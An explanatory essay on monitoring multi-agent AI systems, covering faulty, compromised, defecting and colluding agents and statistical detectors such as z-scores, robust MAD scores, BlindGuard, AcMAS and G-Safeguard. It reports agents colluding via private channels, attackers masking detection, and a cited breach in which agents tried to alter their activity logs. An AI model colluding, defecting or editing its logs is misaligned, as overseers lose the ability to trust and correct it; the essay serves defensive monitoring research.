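# Detecting misbehaving agents when honest agents differ

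## What counts as misbehaviour among AI agents, and what can a monitor see?

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a language model, that takes actions towards a task with some autonomy. It can open files, call other software and send messages, and it chooses its next step based on the results. Several agents that share tasks, messages, tools or an environment form a multi-agent system. Detecting misbehaviour in such a system means working out, from records of what the agents did, whether any of them has departed from its task or its rules. Many methods look for the agent that behaves unlike the rest, which works poorly when honest agents also behave very differently from one another.

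Suppose a company runs three agents: a coding agent that maintains its software, a billing agent that writes its invoices and a research agent that collects material on competitors. On an ordinary day the coding agent opens about 400 files, the research agent 120 and the billing agent 20. One day the billing agent opens 60 files, including 40 customer contracts that it doesn't need for any invoice, and copies those contracts to a folder outside the billing system. The company is the agents' operator, and the monitor is the software or person it assigns to watch them. The billing agent is a misbehaving agent, and the other two are honest agents. An honest agent is any agent that pursues the task its operator gave it, within its rules, even if it works in an unusual way.

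Suppose the monitor only counts files and compares each agent with the average of the three. On an ordinary day the average is 180 files, and the billing agent is 160 below it. On the day of the copying the average is 193, and the billing agent is only 133 below it. The billing agent moved closer to the average by breaking its rules. The coding agent, which did nothing wrong, is furthest from the average on both days.

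An agent's behaviour is unusual if it differs from other behaviour and wrong if it breaks a rule, and it can be both, either or neither. Counting the files the billing agent opens can help show only whether its behaviour is unusual. To determine whether it is wrong, somebody must have written down what the agent may open. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organisations deploy agents without drawing that boundary clearly.

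### Four kinds of misbehaviour

The billing agent may have copied the contracts for any of several reasons, and a monitor would need different records to identify each one.

The agent may simply have made an error, or fault, such as reading "customer records" to include contracts. Faults tend to show up as wrong outputs, failed calls to other software or pointless repetition, but they do not always spoil the final result. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on five language models through escape-room puzzles with known answers, which let them label every action as right or wrong. Between 7.7% and 30.4% of the failed actions, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents solved anyway, so a monitor that checks only results would miss them. Errors in choosing the next puzzle never prevented a solution, while errors in the last step always did.

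An agent may also be compromised, meaning that an outsider has gained influence over it. For example, an emailed invoice may contain text that tells the agent to copy the contracts. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four places where an attacker may start: content or services outside the system, an ordinary user's account, one of the member agents, and shared infrastructure such as the router or the common memory. The harm often appears far from the entry point. In one attack described in the review, outside content enters the system, and trusted agents relay it until it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Each step can look valid on its own, so a monitor has to trace the instruction's origin, and the authority behind it, along the whole chain to see the violation.

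Defection is one agent taking a private advantage at the expense of the group's shared aim. If the three agents share a daily computing budget, the billing agent might spend most of it on indexing contracts to speed up its own invoices. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, list six forms, from plain greed to panic buying. They note that a defector may keep using polite, cooperative language throughout, so a monitor can learn more from what it consumes than from what it says. They tested this with four agents sharing a simulated resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. With the model GPT-4.1-mini, groups of cooperators lasted all 12 rounds and never exceeded the sustainable limit. With one defector, the resource lasted 5.2 rounds on average, and 34.4% of withdrawals exceeded the limit.

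In the same experiment, groups running on Mistral-7B, a small model, exhausted the resource after a single round even when nobody had told any agent to defect, and 43% of their withdrawals were over the limit. That is more overuse than the GPT-4.1-mini groups showed with a defector among them. A monitor can therefore treat overuse as evidence of defection only if it has information about how well those agents manage a resource when they are trying to.

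In collusion, two or more agents form a coalition and coordinate towards an aim their operator did not approve. For example, the billing agent might copy the contracts and the research agent, whose job includes outside correspondence, might send them on. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by the damage to the group's shared objective, compared with normal operation. It also found that some agents plan collusion in their messages but don't carry it out, while others favour their partners without writing anything suspicious. When the researchers gave two agents with ordinary instructions a private channel, 11 of 19 models shifted the result at least slightly in the pair's favour. A language model that read the messages raised its suspicion rating by a full point, on a scale from 0 to 5, for only 2 of the 19.

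Agents can collude without a private channel. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) separates explicit collusion, in which agents exchange strategic information, from implicit collusion, in which they converge on the same strategy without communicating. Implicit collusion is hard to tell from coincidence. As Yang and colleagues point out, agents that share a model, a prompt or a source of evidence can become dependent on one another without plotting, so their agreement is weak evidence of collusion. Operators also deploy groups of agents because they want them to coordinate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the task of separating useful coordination from harmful coordination the boundary problem.

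These kinds can overlap, since an attacker who compromises two agents may have them collude. But collusion is a relation between agents, whereas a fault, a compromise or a defection belongs, at least in principle, to a particular agent. A monitor that examines agents one at a time may therefore miss collusion.

### How honest agents differ

Heterogeneity means the differences among honest agents. Some differences come from the current task. For example, the billing agent may have good reason to open 2,000 files in the week of an audit. Others come from the role, meaning an agent's standing position and permissions. Nakamura and colleagues built a hospital simulation in which one agent provisions resources for all the departments, so its ordinary decisions affect the other agents far more than theirs affect it. The wording of instructions matters too, since an agent told to check everything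 will read and write more than one told to be quick.

Honest agents also differ because they run on different language models, or backbones. In the puzzles of Ma and colleagues, agents on DeepSeek-R1 always chose the next puzzle correctly but picked the right clue out of distracting material only 46.2% of the time. Agents on GPT-4.1 chose the right puzzle 70.9% of the time and the right clue 97.2% of the time. An error rate that is routine for one backbone would be alarming in another, and the stronger models did not make fewer errors of every type.

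Honest agents also differ in ability, and there is no sharp line between low ability and fault. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which stronger and weaker agents worked on the same mathematics problems. Before any discussion, the stronger agents answered about 80% correctly and the weaker ones about 25%. The paper classes the weaker agents as both "faulty" and "honest" because they make many errors but follow the protocol, and it reserves "adversarial" for agents that abandon the protocol. This classification is reasonable, but an operator still has to decide how much error to accept from an agent before treating it as broken, and the data do not determine that threshold.

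Style alone can mislead a detector. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a detector that flags an agent mainly when the meaning of its message strays from its context. In one failure case, the agents had to estimate the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. Most did the expected calculation in a few lines. An honest agent that added an assumption or used an unfamiliar format could look like an outlier and be removed from the discussion. A malicious agent could stay on topic, talk about real-world nuance and steer the others without straying far enough to be flagged.

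### What a monitor can read

A monitor can use roughly four kinds of record. Messages are what agents write to one another and to people. Tool calls are their requests to other software, such as opening a file, running a query or sending an email. Outcomes are the state of the world afterwards, such as a paid invoice or an empty fishery. Activations are the numbers inside a language model as it produces text, which a small classifier, called an activation probe, can read directly. Records can be detailed even without activations. For every step, the logs of Ma and colleagues include the acting agent, the type of action, the messages in and out, the amount of text processed and the time taken.

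Monitors differ in how much of an agent they can see. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) sorts methods for detecting faulty reasoning into white-box, grey-box and black-box according to the input they need. As these terms are usually used, a white-box method needs the model's internals, a grey-box method needs only partial information, such as the probabilities of the words the model produced, and a black-box method needs only the text. A company that rents its models from a developer can normally use only black-box methods, though sometimes it can use grey-box ones too. For example, it can see which files its billing agent opened but not the activations behind that choice.

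Monitors also face a trade-off between coverage and detail. Yang and colleagues observe that a monitor placed next to one agent may hold a detailed history of its neighbours, while a central monitor covers more of the system but has coarser logs and concentrates sensitive information in one place. Neither provides evidence about interactions it cannot see. The clearest gap is in interactions between companies. If the billing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, each operator has only its own half of the exchange, and Arora said that good tools for watching an interaction across two organisations do not yet exist.

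Records can also be false. Arora cited the inquiry into the 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The inquiry found that about a fifth of those agents had tried to alter their activity logs. A monitor therefore needs at least some records that the agents cannot edit, such as the file server's own records.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector uses such records to compute an anomaly score, which measures how far an agent's behaviour is from what the operator expects. The expectation may be a pooled baseline, one standard for all agents, such as the average of 180 files, or a conditional baseline, specific to the agent's role, task, backbone, peers or past. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags everything that scores above it.

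Suppose the company tests a detector on 220 episodes, an episode being one agent's work on one task, and knows from careful review that 20 of them contain misbehaviour. The counts here are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving episodes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest episodes | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The false alarm rate is the share of honest episodes that the detector flags, here 10 of 200, or 5%. Detection power, often called recall, is the share of misbehaving episodes it flags at that false alarm rate, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Judging a detector requires both figures, because lowering the threshold can raise both. With a lower threshold, the detector might catch 16 of the 20 misbehaving episodes but also flag 30 honest ones, which gives 80% power at a 15% false alarm rate. A detector that flagged every episode would have 100% power but be useless, because it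 would flag all the honest episodes too. Of the 22 flags in the table, 12 are correct. This share falls steeply when misbehaviour is rarer than in this test.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common summary that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random misbehaving episode scores higher than a random honest one, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 20 times 200, or 4,000, such pairs, and if the misbehaving episode scores higher in 3,600 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over every threshold, including those with false alarm rates no operator would accept. An AUROC of 0.90 is compatible with the table above, in which the detector misses 8 of the 20 misbehaving episodes.

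### Who did it, and was it on purpose?

All these measures concern whether something is wrong. If the contracts turn up on a public website, the company knows that without a detector, but it still has to find out which agent is responsible and whether that agent made a mistake or was serving some other aim. A detector that scores whole runs of the group could have an AUROC of 1.0 without identifying any individual agent.

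Identifying the agent at fault is hard even when everyone knows the run failed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 184 failed runs in which experts had marked the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. On the 58 runs from a hand-designed system, the best method identified the right agent 74% of the time, compared with 12% for random choice, and the exact step 33% of the time. On the 126 runs from automatically assembled teams, the best figures were 69% for the agent, compared with 29% for random choice, and 50% for the step. The ranking of the top methods deserves less weight, because the first and third differ by only about one run on the smaller set.

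Much of the difficulty arises because errors pass from one agent to the next, so an early mistake becomes visible in the work of an agent that only built on it. A trace can show how the harm spread, but Yang and colleagues caution that establishing the cause requires a further comparison, for example with a run that leaves out the suspect interaction. The problem is even harder for collusion, and Nakamura and colleagues assume in their audits that the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition.

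It is harder to tell why an agent did something than which agent did it. Lee and colleagues treat an agent that errs and an agent that lies as indistinguishable to the other agents, which receive the same wrong answer from both. A monitor with more information can also fail to tell them apart. *LumiMAS* (2025) presents a monitoring framework with a classifier that sorts anomalies by type, and in its tests the classifier mistook deliberate manipulation for ordinary hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. The remedy depends on the cause. If the billing agent misread its instructions, the company can reword them, but if an attacker is steering it, the company has to revoke the agent's passwords and find out how the attacker got in. Idowu and colleagues add that it is nearly impossible to prove whether a language model agent meant to coordinate or arrived at a profitable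 arrangement by accident, and that penalties imposed without clear attribution risk being arbitrary.

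## How does a detector find agents that stray from the group?

A monitor has to pick out a suspect before anyone can establish which agent caused a problem and why. Detectors that compare agents with one another do this in four steps. They turn each agent's behaviour into numbers, called features, estimate what is normal, measure how far each agent is from normal, and flag the agents beyond a threshold. The features can be simple counts, such as the number of files opened, or the hundreds of values that a language model uses to represent a piece of text.

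### Mean and standard deviation

Suppose the company now runs six billing agents that all do the same job. One day they open 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 60 files, and the agent that opened 60 is copying contracts. The mean is 26.7 files. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean, is 16.4. An agent's z-score is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

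z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The copying agent's z-score is (60 − 26.7) / 16.4, or 2.03. A common rule flags scores above 3 or below −3. If the values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, only about 1 in 370 falls outside that range, according to the teaching website Statistics By Jim. A company that checked 370 honest agents a day would then expect about one false alarm a day.

The rule misses the copying agent, and would miss it even if it had opened a million files. In a group of n agents, no z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.04 for six. To see why, suppose five agents open the same number of files and the sixth opens d more. The sixth agent raises the mean by d/6, so it lies 5d/6 above the mean. The standard deviation is d/√6, so the agent's z-score is 5/√6, or 2.04, whatever the value of d. The limit exceeds 3 only in groups of 11 or more, and many multi-agent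 systems are smaller than that.

One remedy is to compare each agent with a norm computed from only the other agents. The other five billing agents have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so the copying agent is 25 standard deviations from their mean.

### Masking and swamping

Leaving one agent out stops working when two agents misbehave. Suppose the agent that opened 22 files starts copying contracts too, so the counts are 18, 19, 20, 21, 60 and 60. When the detector leaves out one copying agent, the other stays in the comparison group and raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so each copying agent's score is now only 1.8.

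Statisticians call this masking, where outliers distort the norm so much that they no longer stand out from it. The same distortion can make honest agents look like outliers, which statisticians call swamping. Suppose the company flags any agent more than 10 files from the mean. When all six agents are honest, the mean is about 20 and the detector flags none of them. Two copying agents raise the mean to 33, which puts the four honest agents 12 to 15 files below it, so the detector flags all six.

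Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, describe the usual remedy, which is to fit the norm to the majority of the data first and then flag whatever deviates from it. The simplest way is to replace the mean with the median, the middle value. For the standard deviation, one can substitute the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median of the distances from the median. The resulting score is

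M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The factor 0.6745 makes M comparable to a z-score when the data follow a normal distribution. For the six agents the median is 20.5 and the MAD is 2:

| Files opened | Distance from mean | z-score | Distance from median | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −15 | −0.7 | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| 19 | −14 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | −13 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 21 | −12 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
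| 60 | +27 | +1.3 | +39.5 | +13.3 |
| 60 | +27 | +1.3 | +39.5 | +13.3 |

In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggested treating a value as an outlier when M is above 3.5 or below −3.5. That rule flags both copying agents here and none of the honest ones.

Formal tests for outliers also have difficulty when the number of outliers is unknown. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a test for a single outlier and recommends other tests if there may be more. One of these is the Tietjen-Moore test, which requires the user to specify the exact number of suspected outliers, according to NIST's *Tietjen-Moore Test for Outliers*. An operator looking for misbehaving agents rarely knows how many there are.

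An attacker can also cause masking on purpose. In one *BlindGuard* test, a compromised agent tried to draw the detector's attention by writing something unrelated to the question, while its partners misled the group more subtly.

### Distance with several features

A monitor usually tracks more than one feature per agent, and the features tend to be correlated. For example, billing agents that write more invoices also open more files. An agent that opens many files while writing few invoices is suspicious, even if neither count is extreme.

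Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring how far a point lies from the centre of the data relative to the size and shape of the whole cloud of points. If x is an agent's list of features, m the list of means and S the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together, then the squared distance is

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

With two features it simplifies. Let a and b be the agent's two z-scores and r the correlation between the features. Then

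D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose files and invoices have a correlation of 0.9. An agent having a busy day is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both, and its squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 2.4. An agent that is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on files and 1.5 below on invoices has a D² of 45. Separate z-scores would treat the two agents alike.

The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which D² follows if the features are normally distributed. For two features and a 1% false alarm rate, it is 9.2, so the detector flags only the second agent. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this kind of threshold to find corrupted observations received by a learning agent.

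Masking and swamping affect this distance too, because outliers can shift the centre and stretch the cloud towards themselves. In a set of wine measurements in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017), no ordinary Mahalanobis distance was exceptionally large, but a robust version exposed eight outliers. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) describes how the robust version works. It searches subsets containing at least about half of the observations for the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume of the cloud, so the search finds the most tightly packed core. The detector then calculates the centre and shape from that core alone. Masking and swamping also occur when the norm is a fitted relationship, such as the expected number of files for a given number of invoices. In *Cellwise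 and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026), ordinary regression makes both errors and a robust regression avoids them.

### Norms taken from the current group

Much of what language model agents do is produce text, which a detector has to turn into numbers. It usually uses a small language model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Mahalanobis distance is of little use on embeddings from a single group because it requires the inverse of a covariance matrix, and a matrix estimated from eight agents with hundreds of features each has no inverse. Detectors often use cosine similarity instead, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

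*BlindGuard* embeds each agent's reply, then joins three embeddings end to end: the agent's own, the average over its neighbours (the agents it exchanges messages with) and the average over the whole system. A small neural network turns the result into a shorter list of numbers, zᵢ, for each agent i. The method uses both averages because an agent surrounded by its accomplices may agree with all its neighbours but still differ from the system as a whole.

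The network learns from normal runs only, so it has no real attackers to practise on. BlindGuard creates substitutes by picking some agents at random and corrupting their embeddings:

corrupted x = x + 0.8 × (length of x) × (random direction)

In hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to x, so adding the noise turns the embedding by about 39 degrees. Training then moves the normal agents' lists closer together and further from the corrupted ones, a procedure called contrastive learning. The corrupted embeddings also enter the neighbour and system averages, so the network gets some training on contaminated averages. But the noise moves each corrupted agent's embedding in a different direction, whereas real attackers may all push the same false answer and so resemble one another.

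In use, the anomaly score of agent i in a group of N is its negative average similarity to all the agents:

s(i) = −(1/N) × Σⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Suppose a group of eight agents contains three attackers. The similarity is 0.9 between two honest agents or two attackers, 0.3 between an honest agent and an attacker, and 1 between an agent and itself. An honest agent scores −(1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3)/8, or −0.69. An attacker scores −(1 + 2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3)/8, or −0.54, which is higher and therefore more anomalous.

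BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores because its main tests always contain exactly three compromised agents. Like the Tietjen-Moore test, this method requires the correct number of compromised agents in advance. In a group of eight honest agents, it would still flag three, a false alarm rate of 37.5%. The paper also tests a fixed threshold for cases where the number is unknown. After flagging an agent, BlindGuard cuts its communication links so its messages can't spread.

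*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes XG-Guard, a detector that also takes its norm from the current group. It averages the representations of all the agents in a dialogue to get the dialogue's theme, and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. The theme changes with the subject, so a group discussing tax isn't anomalous just because the training dialogues were about chemistry. In training, the detector learns to match agents in normal dialogues with the theme of their own dialogue and not with that of another.

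XG-Guard measures this distance twice, once for the whole reply and once for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. An attack may be a short phrase in an otherwise ordinary reply, and averaging over the reply can hide it. The token scores also show the operator which words led to the flag, such as an instruction to find someone's personal details. But a few very unusual tokens can pull the token-level theme towards themselves, which is another case of masking. To limit this, XG-Guard puts the two sets of scores on a common scale, multiplies the token score by the covariance between the two sets, and adds the result to the reply score. If the token scores rank the agents in roughly the opposite order to the reply scores, the covariance is negative, and multiplying by it reverses the token ranking. The correction therefore relies on the reply-level theme being sound.

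### A norm stored from earlier runs

An attack doesn't always make an agent's text look unusual. In an example from *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to say whether hertz measure pitch. The attacker gives it encyclopedia-style passages that make the plausible claim that pitch also depends on context and harmonics. The passages steer the agent towards answering "no", but their wording doesn't look malicious.

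Their detector, AcMAS, therefore reads activations instead of text. Each time an agent produces a response, it takes the activation vector hᵢ from the model's final layer at the last token, which can reflect everything that came before. It compares this with a prototype μ, the average of activations from runs known to be normal, after scaling each of them to length 1. The score is the cosine distance:

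δ(i) = 1 − cos(hᵢ, μ)

By default, AcMAS flags an agent when δ is above 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. The prototype requires only normal runs, but Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using validation data with the compromised agents labeled. An operator without examples of attacks would have to set the threshold another way.

AcMAS and BlindGuard both measure how similar an agent is to an average, because averaging an agent's cosine similarities to every member of a group ranks the agents exactly as their similarity to the group's average direction would. BlindGuard computes the average from the agents it is judging, while AcMAS computes it from earlier runs, so misbehaving agents can't mask one another in AcMAS as long as the stored prototype stays fixed.

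When agents work in coordinated rounds, AcMAS updates the prototype after each round, keeping 70% of the old prototype and taking 30% from the agents it has just classed as normal. A misbehaving agent that escapes detection therefore influences the prototype used in the next round. Xu and colleagues keep most of the old prototype partly to limit this effect, and they list attacks that shift activations gradually as an open problem.

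A stored norm must also match the agents it is used to check. Activations from different backbones are not comparable, so each backbone needs its own prototype. The prototype must suit the type of task too. With one built from common-sense questions, AcMAS flagged every honest agent on tool-using tasks. AcMAS responds to a flag by pushing the agent's activations back towards the prototype, so a false alarm can alter an honest agent's work.

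### Learning from labelled attackers

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on examples of attackers, so it needs no explicit norm. They ran groups of agents on test questions, with some agents assigned the role of attacker, and recorded the conversations. They represented each conversation as a graph, with agents as points and messages as the lines between them. Embeddings represent what each agent wrote and what each pair exchanged.

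A graph neural network then updates each agent's list of numbers in several steps. At each step, it combines the agent's own list with a summary of the messages the agent receives and their senders' lists. After two steps, an agent's list also reflects agents two links away. A final layer turns the list into a probability that the agent is an attacker. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the labelled attackers and low ones to the other agents. Once trained, G-Safeguard checks the group after each round of dialogue and cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

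Because the network learns what separates attackers from other agents, it can in principle learn to ignore differences among honest agents, provided the training conversations contain them. The operator also doesn't have to specify how many attackers there are. But the operator does need labelled attacks that resemble future ones, and real attacks come without labels. BlindGuard and XG-Guard avoid that requirement by assuming more about how honest agents behave.

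### What a pooled baseline assumes

A detector that takes its norm from the group it judges assumes that most of the group is honest. Pan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. In the eight-agent example, if five agents were attackers instead of three, an honest agent would score −0.54 and an attacker −0.69, so the detector would rank the honest agents as the most anomalous. A median would not help, because it also follows the majority. If four of the six billing agents copied contracts and opened 60 files each, the median would be 60. AcMAS with a fixed prototype doesn't need an honest majority in the current group, but the stored runs must be honest.

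The detector also relies on misbehaviour moving an agent away from the honest ones in the features it measures. BlindGuard's artificial corruption assumes this, since it moves every agent it corrupts. If an attacker's replies were as similar to the honest replies as the honest replies are to one another, all eight scores would be the same and the detector could do no better than chance. Better features can help, such as the activations AcMAS reads, which may change even when an attack leaves the wording normal.

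Finally, honest agents' replies have to be similar to one another. In the simplest experiments this is nearly guaranteed, because all the agents answer the same question, often with the same instructions. But suppose one of the five honest agents in the group of eight has a specialist role, and its replies have a similarity of only 0.3 to everyone else's. Its anomaly score is −(1 + 7 × 0.3)/8, or −0.39. The three attackers still resemble one another, so they stay at −0.54, and the other four honest agents score −0.61. The specialist is now the most anomalous agent, so if the detector flags three agents, it removes the specialist and two attackers and leaves the third attacker in the group.

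## How much detection power is lost when honest agents differ?

The detector removed the specialist because an honest agent can differ from the rest of the group as much as a misbehaving one does. A simple model of the scores shows how much such differences reduce detection power.

### The power formula

Suppose each honest agent has its own average anomaly score. These averages follow a normal distribution around the group average m, with standard deviation τ (tau), the between-agent spread. From one episode to the next, an agent's score also varies around its own average with standard deviation σ (sigma), the within-agent noise. If the two kinds of variation are independent, their variances add, so honest scores as a whole have standard deviation

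s = √(σ² + τ²)

A detector with a pooled baseline flags any score above m + zs. The number z depends on the false alarm rate α, and for a rate of 1% it is 2.33. Misbehaviour adds a shift δ (delta) to the agent's own average, so a misbehaving agent's score has mean m + δ and the same standard deviation s. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is

power = 1 − Φ((zs − δ)/s) = Φ(δ/s − z)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Heterogeneity enters only through s. It raises the threshold, and the shift stays the same size. With σ = 1, δ = 3 and a 1% false alarm rate, the results are:

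| τ | s | Threshold above the mean | Power | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.29 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 5.20 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

The AUROC in this model is Φ(δ/(s√2)) and falls much more slowly than the power. The detector here misses 84% of the misbehaving agents even though its AUROC is 0.83, which may look respectable in a comparison of methods. Restoring 75% power at τ = 2 would require a shift of 6.7 instead of 3.

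An operator can estimate both kinds of variation from trusted runs. If each agent does k runs, the variance among a single agent's runs estimates σ². The variance of the agents' averages, minus σ²/k, estimates τ².

The spread between honest agents can be much larger than the effect of misbehavior. In the first example, the three agents' ordinary counts of 400, 120 and 20 files have a standard deviation of about 197, while the billing agent's copying added only 40 files. In a large fleet with normally distributed counts and that spread, a pooled file count with a 1% false alarm rate would catch an agent that copied 40 extra files at most 1.7% of the time, compared with 1% for flagging agents at random.

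A detector's threshold would stay low if its designer ignored τ, for example by measuring the noise on one agent and assuming the others were the same. At τ = 2, the detector would then catch 62% of misbehaving agents, but it would also flag 15% of honest ones instead of the intended 1%.

Geneticists have the same problem when they test thousands of genes at once. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, note that the scores of unaffected genes often don't have the spread that theory predicts, possibly because of unsuspected variation between genes. They follow a suggestion by the statistician Bradley Efron and rescale all the scores using their observed mean and standard deviation. This pooled baseline brings the false alarm rate back to roughly the intended level, but the standard deviation now includes the variation between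 genes, so a real effect has to be larger to be detected.

### Watching for longer

Averaging each agent's score over k independent episodes reduces the noise variance to σ²/k. It has no effect on τ, because an agent's average remains different from other agents' averages however precisely the monitor measures it. As k grows, power approaches Φ(δ/τ − z). For the same shift and false alarm rate as before:

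| Episodes averaged | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

When honest agents are alike, ten episodes are enough to catch nearly every misbehaving agent. When honest agents differ, with τ = 2, ten episodes raise detection power only from 0.16 to 0.20, and a thousand more would add less than a percentage point.

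These figures also assume that the agent misbehaves in every episode. *DART* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for groups of language model agents, includes a test with attackers that corrupted only some of their outputs, 70% for one and 60% for another. The honest outputs lowered their average anomaly scores, so the system took longer to isolate them. In the model here, an agent that misbehaves in 60% of episodes has an average shift of 1.8 instead of 3, and at τ = 2 the long-run power drops from 0.20 to 0.08.

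Removing τ requires a conditional baseline, which describes what is normal for the particular agent or its situation. Pan and colleagues gave XG-Guard its changing theme for a similar reason.

### When misbehaviour is rare

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agents and 10 of them misbehave. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector flags about 100 honest agents, whatever the value of τ. If τ is 0, it also flags 7.5 misbehaving agents on average, so one flag in 14 is correct. If τ is 2, it flags 1.6 misbehaving agents on average, and one flag in 63 is correct.

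If π is the share of agents that misbehave, Bayes' theorem gives the share of flags that are correct:

correct share = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

When π is small, this fraction depends mostly on the false alarm rate. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that each affect ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share to 58%, whereas raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 with perfect detection would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring the alarms long before so few were genuine, and he cited studies of plant operators suggesting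 that even 50% false alarms would destroy their trust.

A stricter threshold helps if honest agents are alike. With τ = 0 and a threshold 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, the detector flags between three and four misbehaving agents on average and about the same number of honest ones. At τ = 2, the corresponding threshold still flags three or four honest agents, but it catches a misbehaving one only about once in five screenings. Raising the threshold until half the flags were correct would reduce this to roughly once in 10,000 screenings.

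Small experiments provide little evidence about false alarm rates this low. In the test described above, *DART* isolated all three malicious agents and none of the 19 honest ones. If the agents' scores are independent, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would still produce no false alarms among 19 honest agents 38% of the time. The result is compatible with rates up to about 15%.

### Controlling the share of wrong flags

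An operator with few investigators may care more about the share of flags that are wrong than about the false alarm rate. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed controlling the expected value of this share, which is called the false discovery rate. The share counts as zero when the detector flags nobody.

Their procedure uses p-values. An agent's p-value is the chance that an honest agent would score at least as high. With m agents and a target rate q, the operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position i for which

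p(i) ≤ (i/m) × q

The procedure then flags the agents in positions 1 to i. The cut-off becomes more lenient when there are more small p-values, because a few wrong flags matter less among many correct ones.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate this with a trial of two heart attack treatments that made 15 comparisons. The older Bonferroni method, which limits the chance of making even one false claim, requires each p-value to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and three comparisons pass. The fourth smallest p-value, 0.0095 for a reduction in deaths, fails under Bonferroni but passes under their procedure, which sets its limit at (4/15) × 0.05, or 0.0133.

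Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q if the tests are independent. Tests of agents that share a backbone or work on the same task may not be independent. The guarantee also requires p-values that reflect the real spread of honest scores. If the operator computes them from σ and leaves out τ, many honest agents will have tiny p-values and the guarantee will no longer hold.

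Benjamini and Hochberg also found in simulations that power falls as the number of tests rises. With 10,000 agents and a target of 10%, flagging just one agent requires its p-value to be below 0.00001, which means a score at least 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. With τ = 0 and δ = 3, the procedure would find about one of the ten misbehaving agents on average. With τ = 2, it would flag nobody in nearly nine screenings out of ten. The operator no longer has to investigate 100 honest agents, but almost all the misbehaving ones go undetected.

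### Knowing that someone misbehaves and knowing who

Even when no single agent stands out, there may be slightly too many high scores overall. The statistician John Tukey illustrated this kind of reasoning with a story about a young researcher who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced about 12.5. Tukey called the comparison between the observed and the expected number "higher criticism". For n scores and a level α, the statistic is

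HC(α) = √n × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

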